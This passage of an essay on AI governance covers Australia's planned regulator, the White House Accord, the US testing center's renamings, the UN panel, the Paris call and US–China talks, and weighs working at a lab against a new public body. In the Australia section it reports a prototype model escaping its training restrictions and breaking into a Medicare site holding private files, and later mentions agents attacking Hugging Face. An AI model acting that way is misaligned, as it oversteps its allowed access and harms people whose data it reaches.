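| US testing center | None by law | $10 million a year | Who runs it and whether it will publish |
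| California, New York and Illinois | Require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits | Mostly existing state offices | Who may audit, and whether Congress steps in |
| Australia's planned regulator | Enforce six duties, with penalties | Not announced | Most definitions |

### Australia after the Medicare incident

Australia is at the earliest stage. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, reaching a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that officials check once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

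Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable. On November 10 his government announced an AI safety regulator to enforce the new mandatory standards for frontier companies. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies but has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons. The police have received no formal report of a crime and have not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

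The sequence fits Kingdon's account well. Albanese had already committed his government in July to legislating national AI standards, two months before it learned of the breach. A parliamentary committee then sent him early advice on October 12, and Piper Alderman traces each of the six duties in the November plan to that letter. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
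- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the standards change.

The breach probably explains why incident reports got so much attention. It is harder to say whether Australia would have created a regulator without the breach.

The government expects to give further details by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not yet defined a frontier AI company, but possible criteria include computing power, capability and revenue. Existing laws already use different computing thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, ten times as high.

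The drafters also have to specify what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, what independent evaluators may see, and whether penalties can apply to individual directors. The review suggested considering a crime of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply to a developer that took no reasonable steps to stop its model from causing damage. Courts would then have to define reasonable steps, unless the new standards had already done so.

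Another open choice is how far the government can use a company's own report against the company. The committee wanted to extend legal protections for companies that voluntarily disclose incidents. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has agreed to explore something similar.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the regulator can fine a lab $10 million for an intrusion and another $50 million for hiding it, and that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden intrusion. Reporting costs the lab $10 million, while silence costs it an average of 0.1 × $60 million = $6 million. A lab that cared only about money would keep quiet unless the chance of discovery were above one in six. Waiving the $10 million fine for labs that report promptly would make reporting cheaper at any chance of discovery, but it would also remove one of the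 lab's reasons to prevent the intrusion.

Under the plan, the regulator would enforce the rules, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and assess models. The United States divided workplace safety in a similar way in 1970, though nobody seems to have proposed the Australian split in order to weaken the regulator. A small country has few people who can test frontier models, so putting them in one institute makes sense. But if the institute's budget later fell, the regulator could lack the evidence it needs to impose penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the qualified testers will come from.

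Moe would also expect opponents to shape the bill, and they will have the opportunity because Albanese's party has no Senate majority and needs votes from other parties. The government also wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give it more influence over them. The companies could ask for a gentler regulator in return.

### The White House Accord

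The American federal government chose a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. The Accord is "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

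Crowell & Moring summarize its four layers: each company will have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The Force is temporary, but its charter allows for extending its work or moving it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new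 ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

Members of the Force met the companies on December 3 and announced the first dates (CNA, 2026). By December 31, each company should have its internal team and outside auditor, and should have announced a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. If the Force's 120 days began with Trump's announcement, its report is due on February 1.

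The main reason to call the Accord a founding act is that it could shape later law. The Maloney Act, for example, followed a code that bankers had written five years earlier. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress contains many of the Accord's principles, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The auditors who start work this winter will also develop practices and contracts that a later law might adopt.

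For now the Accord looks more like a substitute. Its auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, and the published summaries mention no right for government agencies or the public to see the results. McCubbins and colleagues would look for somebody who can complain, sue or demand proof, but the Accord gives nobody that role. A company that misses the January date faces embarrassment at most.

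Voluntary promises can also relieve the pressure for a law, which gives companies a reason to like them. President Biden obtained safety commitments from many of the same companies in 2023, and three years later Congress had still passed no general law on frontier models. The promises may not be the reason, since Congress has been slow to regulate technology companies with or without them.

The minimum internal standards due in January will be the first real evidence. If the companies publish them in enough detail for an outsider to check, legislators and state officials can copy them. Under the Accord, the signatories also meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued the labs for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

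### Three names in three years

All of this assumes that an agency shaped early stays that way. The best-documented reason to doubt this is the American testing center, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned its attention towards competitiveness and foreign threats. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

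By October 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

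In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, worries that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion.

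These events show that a president can easily weaken and rename a testing center. They are weaker evidence of capture, meaning control by the labs. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, but nobody has documented a case, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money.

The center was so easy to change partly because it began under an executive order, which the next president could revoke alone. The European AI Office enforces duties that the European Parliament and the member states wrote into law, and both would have to agree to remove those duties. The Commission could still leave the Office understaffed without changing the law.

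This affects the engineer's choice between a lab and a new committee. If the new body were a testing center and her rule lasted only nineteen months, the time the center kept its first name, her 20 percent chance of success would give the rule an expected life of 0.2 × 1.6 ≈ 0.3 years, less than the 0.5 years she could expect at the lab.

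## International institutions for AI

A regulator's powers mostly stop at its country's borders, but the harm it deals with can start outside them, as Australia's Medicare breach did.

International institutions can assess the evidence about what AI systems do, coordinate the testing of models, set rules, or verify that companies and governments follow the rules. Governments find it much easier to agree on evidence than on verification, because a scientific report doesn't commit anyone to anything, while inspectors need permission to enter. By December 2026, governments had set up bodies to assess evidence and coordinate testing and had signed several declarations about rules, but no international body was verifying what the labs were doing.

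| Effort | What it does | Members | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence | 40 experts | Existing UN resources |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses policy | Open to all UN members | Existing UN resources |
| Network of national AI institutes | Coordinates testing | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Members' own budgets |
| September joint statement | Calls for human control of advanced AI | 21 countries and the EU | None of its own |
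| US–China dialogue | Exchanges testing methods and warnings | Two governments | None announced |
| Paris call | Lists voluntary commitments | Nine governments and nine companies | None of its own |

None of these efforts has legal power over a lab.

### The UN panel and the network of institutes

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. Every year they summarize the research on AI's risks and opportunities, but they do not recommend policies or cover military uses. Governments discuss such findings at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

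The Assembly appointed the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach, and China voted in favor.

The AI panel's scientists write their own summary, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. Government approval is slow, but it makes the conclusions awkward to disown later. The AI panel can publish faster, which suits the subject, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can disown them more easily because it never agreed to them. This difference could matter for decades. The first members will also set precedents about which questions to take up and whether to use findings that the labs haven't published. The panel can't demand data from anyone, so its members will know less about the newest models than the evaluators now working inside the labs.

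The network of national AI institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024. It has no treaty and relies mostly on its members' staff, who run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The change dropped "safety" from the network's name, six months after the American institute dropped the word from its own.

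A few specialists can influence a network like this, just as they can influence a standards committee while it is drafting a text. But the network can't be much stronger than its members, and the American member has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its test results.

### The Paris call and its signatories

On September 21, 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the EU called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France didn't sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paris Call mentions a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the September statement.

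Press reports disagree about who signed in Paris because the list kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies on November 9 and described the list as open. The edition dated November 10, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each:

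- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, while Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, no longer appears. All the editions call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification, but the Canadian text omits it, so individual words evidently still mattered to someone on the day of signing.

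The developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the setting of this year's worst incidents, whereas lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models in testing. Because the promise is limited to models "within their control", it doesn't require developers of open-weight models to shut down other people's copies, which they can't do.

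Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could say that its four limited pilots, announced a week later, already satisfy this promise. The signatories promise in general terms to share information about incidents, but they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not in committing to a new international mechanism.

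Governments also agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and to recognize the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, even across borders. Everyone is to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This may be the commitment most worth working on now, because someone has to design the format. A format that leaves out failed tests or test conditions could make models look safer than they are for years.

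The French communiqué set no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks a means of enforcement, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the wording, but said such promises fail if there are "no people to do the follow-ups" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

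Some follow-up may come through other bodies. Representatives of the UN and the OECD attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and the text gives the network of institutes a role in making test results comparable. Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants to promote international AI standards there. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could oversee models in different ways, so the signatories may not all want the same rules.

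### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese account, in which China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments didn't hold a second round while President Biden was in office.

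In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

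InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the agreement on a US-China channel for AI incidents didn't specify when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

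The definition of an incident is probably the most valuable term to settle. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident. If the channel covers only attacks that cause damage, Washington may stay silent, leaving Beijing to guess whether the intrusion was deliberate. But if it covers every unauthorized intrusion, officials on both sides may get so many alerts that they stop reading them. Few people take part in the negotiations over such definitions, and outsiders can influence the choice mostly by advising one of the two governments beforehand.

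The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend that principle to many more decisions. It also resembles one of the limits that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on in February.

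Nobody outside the two armed forces could easily check whether they kept to this principle. The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A dialogue with its own staff and a regular schedule would be more likely to survive a change of president.

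### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

Founding terms often last in international organizations because changing them requires the consent of the states they favor. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each can block the removal of its own veto. In 1965 the UN added four seats to the Council, none with a veto.

People often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI institutions. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, twelve countries negotiated a draft statute, and it opened in 1957. Its founders gave it the job of both spreading nuclear technology for peaceful use and checking that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. They reserved seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear programs and made inspections depend on each state's agreement.

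The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors checked the material and places that a government had declared. Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors count its declared material, while its engineers worked on enriching uranium in buildings the inspectors didn't visit, some at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when a Security Council resolution let them search far more widely.

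In 1992 the IAEA's board affirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections at undeclared sites. In the first big test of this power, a year later, North Korea refused an inspection and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states give more information, admit inspectors to more sites at short notice and allow them to take environmental samples.

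| Fixed at the founding | Added after Iraq | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections need a state's agreement | The Additional Protocol gives wider access | Each state chooses whether to accept it |
| Advanced nuclear countries hold board seats | — | A 1999 amendment to enlarge the board has yet to take effect |
| One agency promotes and polices nuclear technology | More tools for policing | The agency still has both jobs |

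More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, a large change for an organization in its fifth decade. But the old principle of consent remained, and it allowed Iran to stop applying the Protocol in 2021 after several years. The result looks like the sedimented imprint that De Cuyper and colleagues found at the social venture they studied, where new practices were added on top of founding ones that stayed in place.

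A verification body for AI would face the same early choice between checking labs' declarations and searching for undeclared activity. The Paris call leans towards declarations, since it asks developers to disclose known risks. It also combines protecting the public with promoting the widespread adoption of AI, as the IAEA's founders did with their two aims. The comparison has limits because uranium is scarce and hard to hide, while software is easy to copy, so inspectors might have to count chips or monitor large data centers instead.

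### How many international organizations stay alive

International organizations often survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray studied some 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52 percent as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. In *Death of international organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied formal endings and found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer existed.

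These figures weaken the inference that an institution is worth shaping because it is young. Suppose the engineer takes her rule on incident reports to a new international body where, if the body stays active, the rule would last an expected 3.0 years, the same as at the standards committee. If the body has only a 52 percent chance of staying active, and the rule has no effect otherwise, she can expect about 1.6 years. Most international rules also need national governments to apply them. If there is a one-in-four chance that the countries with frontier labs do so, her expected result falls to 0.4 years, slightly less than the 0.5 she could expect at the lab.

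Only the 52 percent figure comes from data, and it may not apply to her case. Gray studied economic organizations, most of them regional, and an AI body might attract more attention from powerful states. But the organizations she studied had founding agreements and members with formal duties. The Paris call and the US–China dialogue aren't organizations in that sense, so they could lapse without anyone recording that they had ended.

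Gray's explanation is more useful to someone choosing between young organizations. She argues that organizations stay alive when they can recruit capable staff and give them some independence, and she used the appeal of the secretariat's host city as one indicator of whether they can recruit such staff. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found in 2021 that organizations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive. The causation may partly run the other way, because governments give more staff to organizations they already want to keep. That objection applies less to the host city, because founders usually choose it early and for political reasons, and few organizations move.

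The AI bodies look weak when judged by their permanent staff. The UN panel borrows its support staff, the network of institutes borrows nearly everyone, and the Paris call has no staff. Trying to get one of them ten permanent employees could therefore do more than trying to improve its next statement.

Institutions that survive may still not achieve their aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), a review of 224 studies, found that the main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms seemed to help. This gives some support to critics who complain that the Paris call lacks enforcement, though the review covered binding treaties and a voluntary call might work differently.

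### An interim institution paid for by donors

*Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that charitable foundations, rather than governments, pay for a working prototype of such an institution and start it immediately. Its staff would develop good practices, publish what they learn as they go, and help governments that are writing incompatible AI laws talk to each other. It would bring together technical, legal and policy expertise that small countries can't assemble alone. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, so he is partly proposing a role for his own field.

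The main argument for foundation funding is speed. Negotiating a permanent intergovernmental body could take years or decades, and AI companies can leave, or threaten to leave, a country whose rules they dislike. Foundations can spend money without waiting for a treaty, and they can afford to lose it if the experiment fails.

The Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the League of Nations' health organization is a fairly good precedent. In the 1920s and 1930s, the foundation paid a large share of the organization's costs, including those of a service that reported epidemics. The World Health Organization later took over much of that work. The funding probably only made international disease reporting start earlier than it otherwise would have, which matters for contingency in MacAskill's formula.

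Philanthropic money for AI was scarce when Harris and Deb wrote. They estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programs from 2018 to 2023. About a third went to governance and policy, or around $17 million a year, which is roughly a fifth of what the UK's institute now spends. Much more could soon be available. If Anthropic's seven founders each give away 80 percent of a $20 billion stake, they will give $112 billion, and 1 percent of that would fund an institute the size of the UK's for fourteen years. But states could reasonably distrust an institution that owed its existence to people who own an AI company.

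An interim institution may also last for decades. In 1947 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a stopgap until they could set up an International Trade Organization. The organization never opened, and the agreement lasted until 1995. To get started quickly, the founders let members keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of the agreement. One of these, an American law that reserves domestic shipping for American-built vessels, still has an exemption at the World Trade Organization. The founders of an interim AI institution should probably choose its voting rules and funding as if they would last for half a century, even though this would slow them down.

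### Bodies without the United States or China

The most obvious weakness of the multilateral efforts is that some of the most important countries and companies have not joined them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call (BetaKit). Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but ten days later Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). If signatories slow down and others don't, the rules may mostly change which companies are ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

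The signatories have also varied a lot from one declaration to the next. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a broader text on open and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. China signed it. Britain signed the November 2026 declaration, but China did not. A government that refuses one voluntary text may therefore sign a later one, and its signature is weak evidence of lasting commitment.

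The objection is weaker for evidence and testing than for binding rules. The UN panel can publish a sound report without an American vote, and a good test format is useful to any institute that copies it. Two of the three frontier labs discussed here also signed the Paris call, although their government did not. Their promise on shutdown mechanisms applies in California as much as in France, though keeping it is voluntary.

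Verification is harder without the great powers, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that some verification is possible without their ratification. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China signed but didn't ratify it. A provisional organization in Vienna has nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The organization can't inspect suspected test sites until the treaty takes effect. Its network works largely because the United States and China host stations and help to pay for them, and neither has offered anything comparable for AI.

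## Where an effort to shape norms has more effect

Someone with a few years to spend shaping the norms of AI development could join a lab, help draft a standard, work for a regulator or try to secure permanent staff for an international body. Writers on this choice disagree about whether labs listen to their employees, whether the chance to write public rules is about to pass, and whether another chance would follow.

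### The case for working inside a lab

The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left to found a forecasting group and co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Only the first group changed anything from inside. Leung and Kokotajlo used what they knew elsewhere, so their careers are better evidence for the value of having worked at a lab than for the value of staying at one.

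The organization's older advice was more guarded. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) recommended some jobs in safety research, security and release policy, but said that wanting to influence a company's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. Most jobs at a lab speed up the development of powerful AI, whatever the employee intends. High pay makes it hard to leave, and someone who joins to change a norm may instead come to accept it, through social pressure from colleagues as well as their good arguments.

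In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers what ten employees who fear losing control of AI could do at a company that is in a hurry and only claims to take the danger seriously. They have little political capital, so they can introduce only measures that the company would find easier to allow than to fight. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work. Another participant thought one more safety employee would add much less at Anthropic, which already has many, which would mean that insiders are most needed at the labs where they would have the least support.

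### The case for going to governments

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, makes the opposite recommendation. Its author runs CeSIA, the French safety group that criticized the Paris call. The essay cites ratings by SaferAI, in which the highest-rated company, Anthropic, scores 35 percent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any lab would score 59 percent, so much of the shortfall could be closed without new research. The author thinks competition will keep the labs from closing it unless the law makes them.

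The essay quotes Shlegeris in support. He thinks researchers could now list some forty fairly easy measures that would remove much of the danger, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. So his advice to the ten insiders is a plan for bad circumstances, and he isn't claiming that a lab is the best place to work.

CeSIA's head also argues that few people do this work, counting roughly 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide and 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These figures suggest that another advocate would be useful but heavily outnumbered. CeSIA's head acknowledges a conflict of interest, since the essay calls for donors to fund the kind of work CeSIA does.

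In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht gives a different reason for choosing new public bodies. He noticed that industry fights binding rules much harder than it fights the founding of an institute. He called the AI safety institutes the main success of the two years after ChatGPT's release. Six months later, the Trump administration renamed the American institute and changed its priorities. Leicht had warned that its link to a contested executive order put it at risk, and the outcome shows that a body that is easy to found can also be easy to redirect.

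### OpenAI's policy window

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI joined those who think time is short. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions responsible for it. He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, even if imperfect, and to apply them only to the handful of labs with the most capable systems. Until then, he wanted states to pass similar laws that Congress could later copy. He also wanted the labs to develop their own standards, with or without the government.

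OpenAI has a large stake in how AI is regulated. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face eight weeks earlier, so new regulation was likely whatever the company said, and a company that helps write the first rules can steer them towards what it already does. But rules limited to the leading labs would cost OpenAI money and spare most of its smaller rivals, which is some evidence that it is sincere. A year earlier, *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) had named OpenAI among the funders of super PACs (political spending groups) that wanted to elect opponents of strict AI regulation.

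Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, some of which it hadn't endorsed before. One would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. CeSIA's head had cited this safeguard as an example of how slowly governments adopt even obvious measures. But the state legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether the governor signed them. Supporting the bills during drafting, when opponents could still weaken them, would have been better evidence that the company wanted to be bound.

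### Preparing for the next opening

Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected political openings to come and go. He predicted deadlock in Congress until the November midterm elections, because parties that want to campaign on an issue have little reason to settle it first. Afterwards, he expected few members to be content with having done nothing about AI. A brief window for legislation might then open in early 2027 and close towards the end of that year, when presidential candidates start using AI as an issue to set themselves apart.

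He advises spending the wait improving the bills politicians will want anyway. Politicians will push laws on child safety and jobs whether or not these do much about the most capable models. Someone concerned about those models could draft a child safety law that requires testing chatbots for deception and flattery instead of checking users' ages.

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, puts the most important decisions even later, after AI can do most human work but before it far exceeds human ability. He thinks detailed rules written today for the more advanced systems would mostly address the wrong problems. He would rather help governments understand the technology and prepare for job losses, so that politicians are ready to decide when the time comes.

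Whether it makes sense to wait and prepare depends on why a window closes. If politicians have lost interest, an election or an accident can revive it. Lehane fears instead that AI will advance faster than any institution can follow, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* raises the same concern. In that case, renewed political interest would come too late to help. CeSIA's head calls the present moment "now or potentially never" and doubts that accidents will teach the right lesson by themselves. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, officials who met CeSIA's head worried about cyberattacks but often asked whether it was all hype.

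Political interest seems to be growing. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The count has doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have discussed these topics publicly by autumn 2027, though doing so doesn't commit members to supporting legislation.

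### A lab and a new body as two urns

The choice between a lab and a new body depends on three quantities:

leverage = shift in the body's rules × chance that the shift lasts × the body's power over outcomes

The urn model of precedents gives a rough value for the shift. Suppose a lab is an urn of 1,000 balls and a new body an urn of 10, and half the balls in each are red. One year of work adds one red ball to either. The expected final share of red then rises by 0.5/1,001 at the lab and 0.5/11 at the new body. If a shift is equally likely to last in both places, the year of work achieves the same at either when

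(0.5 / 11) × power of the new body = (0.5 / 1,001) × power of the lab

so the new body breaks even when its power over outcomes is

11 / 1,001 ≈ 1.1 percent

of the lab's. Now suppose a crisis wipes out most of the lab's precedents and leaves 50 balls, still half of them red. The new body then needs 11/51, or about 22 percent, of the lab's power. A crisis at a lab can therefore make the lab a much better place to work, even though the new body is exactly as easy to shape as before.

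These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has counted the precedents at a lab, and the ratio of a hundred to one is a guess. Staff numbers give a similar result. The European AI Office has 71 people in its two main enforcement units and Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, which would put the break-even point at 72/5,301, or 1.4 percent. But staff numbers don't measure precedents, and a small office can inherit many rules from the organization above it.

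### Which assumption matters most

The table changes the original example in several ways. A higher break-even point is worse for the new body.

| Change to the example | Power the new body needs, as a share of the lab's |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| A shift at the new body is a tenth as likely to last | 11% |
| A year at the lab adds ten red balls instead of one | 11% |
| Other people first add 97 balls to the new body's urn, keeping the colors about even | 11% |
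| A crisis leaves the lab with 50 balls | 22% |
| The same crisis, and a shift at the new body is a tenth as likely to last | 216% |

The row with 97 extra balls uses the number of senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023. If each meeting set one precedent, an office that seemed to have none at the start of the year would have many by the end. A new body's lack of precedents therefore helps the people who reach it before lobbyists do.

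A year of work may also have more effect at a lab than on a government, because an insider is at the lab every day. CeSIA's head cites a study of doorstep campaigning in which a ten-minute conversation shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects almost nothing from a single meeting with a minister's adviser and recommends that several independent people make the same point repeatedly. Even a small influence on a government may therefore take several advocates.

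In the last row of the table, the new body would need more than twice the lab's power, so the lab wins easily. Two changes are enough to produce this result, and both have happened somewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a crisis this summer, and the American testing center kept its original name and purpose for only nineteen months.

Still, each of these changes alone moves the result by at most about twentyfold, while the power of new bodies varies by much more. The UN panel can't demand data from a lab or recommend a policy, so its influence on how a lab trains its next model may be close to zero. A standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to obey could matter more than the internal rules of any one of them. A body's power is therefore the most important thing to estimate before choosing where to work, and its age is a poor guide to its power.

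Judged this way, the European AI Office is probably well above 1.1 percent, because it can restrict a model across the whole European market. It might also exceed 22 percent on decisions about release. It is weaker on training, where lawyers disagree about whether it has any authority. The Paris call has no staff or penalties and might not reach even 1.1 percent. The Standards Authority is the hardest to assess, because its power depends on three labs staying in it.

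The two kinds of institution also influence each other, which the urn model leaves out. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy probably led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and state and European laws later drew on such policies. So a rule at one lab can have most of its effect through the institutions that copy it. Few later lab rules will spread as far as that policy did, because other labs and legislators now have models to work from.

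### Collingridge's dilemma

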